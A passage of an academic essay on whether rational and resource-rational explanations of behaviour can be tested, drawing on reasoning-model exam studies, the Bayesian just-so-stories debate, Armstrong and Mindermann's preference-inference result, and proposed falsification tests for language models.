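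Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models spend effort where it earns the most points. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with points marked beside each question and one token budget for the whole exam. To get the best score, a model has to skip questions that offer few points for a lot of work. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. With 20 questions, the rank correlation between effort and position was −0.48, so later questions tended to get fewer tokens. The correlation between effort and points was only 0.11. Five models did substantial work on an average of 8 of the 20 questions. Telling models to plan their effort made them cover more questions but didn't make them favour the ones worth more points.

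These models had a limited budget and a stated goal, but still did not respond to the value of the questions. One could reasonably object that developers probably train models on one problem at a time, so the models never learned to ration effort across questions. If so, models trained on whole exams should do better.

Potash's results also fit poorly with an explanation based on saving effort. If models gave incoherent answers because they cut their reasoning short, longer reasoning should make their answers more coherent. But when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that produced more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. This comparison did not control the amount of reasoning directly, so an experiment that did would be more convincing.

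### Can a theorist make any behaviour look optimal?

Suppose a mechanic hears a noise that is four times as common in faulty engines as in sound ones, and half of the cars at the garage are faulty. The probability of a fault is 0.8. If missing a fault is as bad as opening a sound engine, the mechanic should open this one, but instead sends the car away. A determined theorist could still call this optimal in at least three ways:

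- The prior was wrong. If only one car in ten at this garage is faulty, the probability of a fault is about 0.31.
- The goal was wrong. If opening a sound engine costs the mechanic more than four times as much as missing a fault, it is better to leave the engine closed even at a probability of 0.8.
- The theorist forgot the cost of thinking. The garage was busy, and working out what the noise meant would have taken too long.

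Each of these may be true, and someone could check them by counting faulty cars, looking at the garage's losses or coming back on a quiet day. The problem arises when a theorist picks whichever one fits without checking it.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love, who later argued for starting from the algorithm, made a broader version of this complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They used "Bayesian Fundamentalism" for attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, with no reference to mental or neural processes. They compared it to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. Their response to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), recommended a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines rational and mechanistic explanations. They objected to isolating the computational level, not to using Bayes' rule.

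Bowers and Davis (2012) went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, whose title refers to Rudyard Kipling's stories about how animals got their features. They argued that theorists can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many ways that Bayesian models become unfalsifiable, and that these models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives. They also thought that many constraints on a theory of the mind come from biology and evolutionary history rather than from the problem being solved.

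Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that Bayesian Fundamentalism does not exist, because Bayesian researchers care about algorithms, study the environment and compare rival models. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argued in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of the models and had not compared the Bayesian framework with specific alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues held that finding that a solution is optimal permits a "teleological explanation", which explains behaviour by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, researchers also treat a model's success as evidence that people are optimal. That would be circular if the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same behaviour.

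The defenders are right that a flexible framework can produce testable models, since theories of mechanism can be just as flexible. That flexibility was Anderson's reason for turning to the environment. But the objection is stronger against some rational analyses than others. The analysis of memory was supported by independent evidence about the environment, whereas the analysis of the card selection task relied only on an assumption that the properties were rare.

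Two later papers criticise choices that readers of a single paper may not see. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on Jones and Love, describes a general tendency to call judgements rational once the data are known. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that theorists can choose which tasks to report and which version of a model to apply to each. As a result, the published models together may give too favourable a picture, even if each one fits well.

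### A perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a formal version of the problem with goals. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. Suppose someone at a drinks machine always chooses tea over coffee. At least three combinations fit:

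| Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the values | Tea |

The first person likes tea, the second dislikes it but always chooses what they want least, and the third doesn't care. Watching them for longer can't tell them apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely.

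Assuming that the person plans perfectly doesn't help either. We can always define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the person then maximises it. Every behaviour is therefore optimal for some goal, so we learn nothing by claiming only that a particular behaviour is.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. Turning a maximiser of a reward into a minimiser of its negative only requires adding two minus signs, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. The perverse explanations in the table are also close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "reward whatever the person does" adds almost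 nothing to that.

Sensible explanations are probably longer. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for chocolate or wine. An explanation that treats this as a mistake has to specify the size of the effect for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make sensible explanations more complex, but they do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

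They consider solving the problem by treating biases as the best use of limited computational resources in the environment where people evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they reject the assumption it requires, that people's goals roughly match evolution's. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get them from behaviour alone.

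### What a known training objective settles

The training program for a network records both the reward and whether training raises or lowers it, so when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, nobody could rescue the theory by claiming that training had rewarded going right. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore doesn't arise for a theory about what training favoured, but it does for a theory about what the finished network is trying to do.

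The theorist still has to choose a prior. For small networks that learn about urns, researchers can derive it from the training tasks, but for a commercial language model they have to guess it from public text. If the prior favours simple solutions, they also need a measure of simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which has three fitted numbers, needed an extra adjustment of this kind in a few cases. The penalty for computation is on record only if training imposed one.

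When a model is trained in several stages, the theorist also regains some freedom to choose which goal explains its behaviour. Suppose a language model gives probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. The theorist could say that the model learned to imitate people, who make the same mistakes, that raters preferred confident answers, or that few of the tasks with checkable answers involved probability. Each explanation cites a real training objective, but unless the theorist specifies the weight of each objective in advance, the three together can fit both coherent and incoherent answers.

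### Tests that an adjustable explanation can fail

One test is to fix an assumption using one set of observations and then use it to predict another. In the reasoning example, we might not know how many points to deduct for the resources a stretch of reasoning uses, but we see the model stop at 90 per cent. If it is using its resources well, the penalty must be between 2 and 10 points, because the first stretch was worth taking and the second wasn't. If we then raise the value of a correct answer from 100 points to 1,000, the second stretch is worth 20 points, so the model should continue for any penalty in that range. If it stops at the same place, the explanation has failed, and the theorist can't save it by choosing another penalty. Writing down the prediction before raising the value also prevents the theorist from deciding afterwards that the model had a different goal.

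Smolin and Wilder's study of beliefs shows how to limit flexibility in practice. A single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough, so they allowed only simple rules in which a stronger belief always makes the corresponding action more likely. They then tested these rules on wordings and subjects that they had not used to fit them. When both were new, the predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. The poor results for weaker models show that the theory can fail this test, so its success with the most capable models is some evidence for it. Giving each case two numbers, or using more flexible rules, did not detectably improve the predictions.

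Good predictions are weak evidence for a rational explanation if a theory that assumes no rationality makes the same ones. In Zhu and Griffiths's study, an account based on noise fitted as well as Bayesian inference, so the results could not favour the Bayesian account. In the exams set by Fan and colleagues, the rule of starting at the first question and continuing until the tokens run out predicts the models' behaviour better than the theory that they weigh points against effort. A rational explanation should predict new data better than a rule like this without using more adjustable parameters.

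Evidence about mechanism can also support fitted numbers, as Jones and Love would want. Guiomar and colleagues described each player's departures from the ideal with a few numbers, such as the rate at which the player forgot earlier evidence. They used these numbers to calculate how the state of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, should change from round to round, and found that its activations changed in a similar way. This is only a correlation, but there would be no reason to expect it if the numbers merely summarised the model's choices.

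Researchers can also change the problem and retrain the network. De Sabbata and colleagues did this once, by adding a penalty for tokens. A harder test would be to train copies of the same model with several different penalties and predict the results beforehand. In the reasoning example, a model that loses 1 point for each stretch of reasoning should continue until it reaches 92 per cent accuracy, one that loses 3 points should stop at 90 per cent, and one that loses 12 should answer at once. On the resource-rational theory, the model should first cut the reasoning that adds least accuracy. If the penalty simply made the model write less, we would expect its answers to shrink by about the same proportion on every question.
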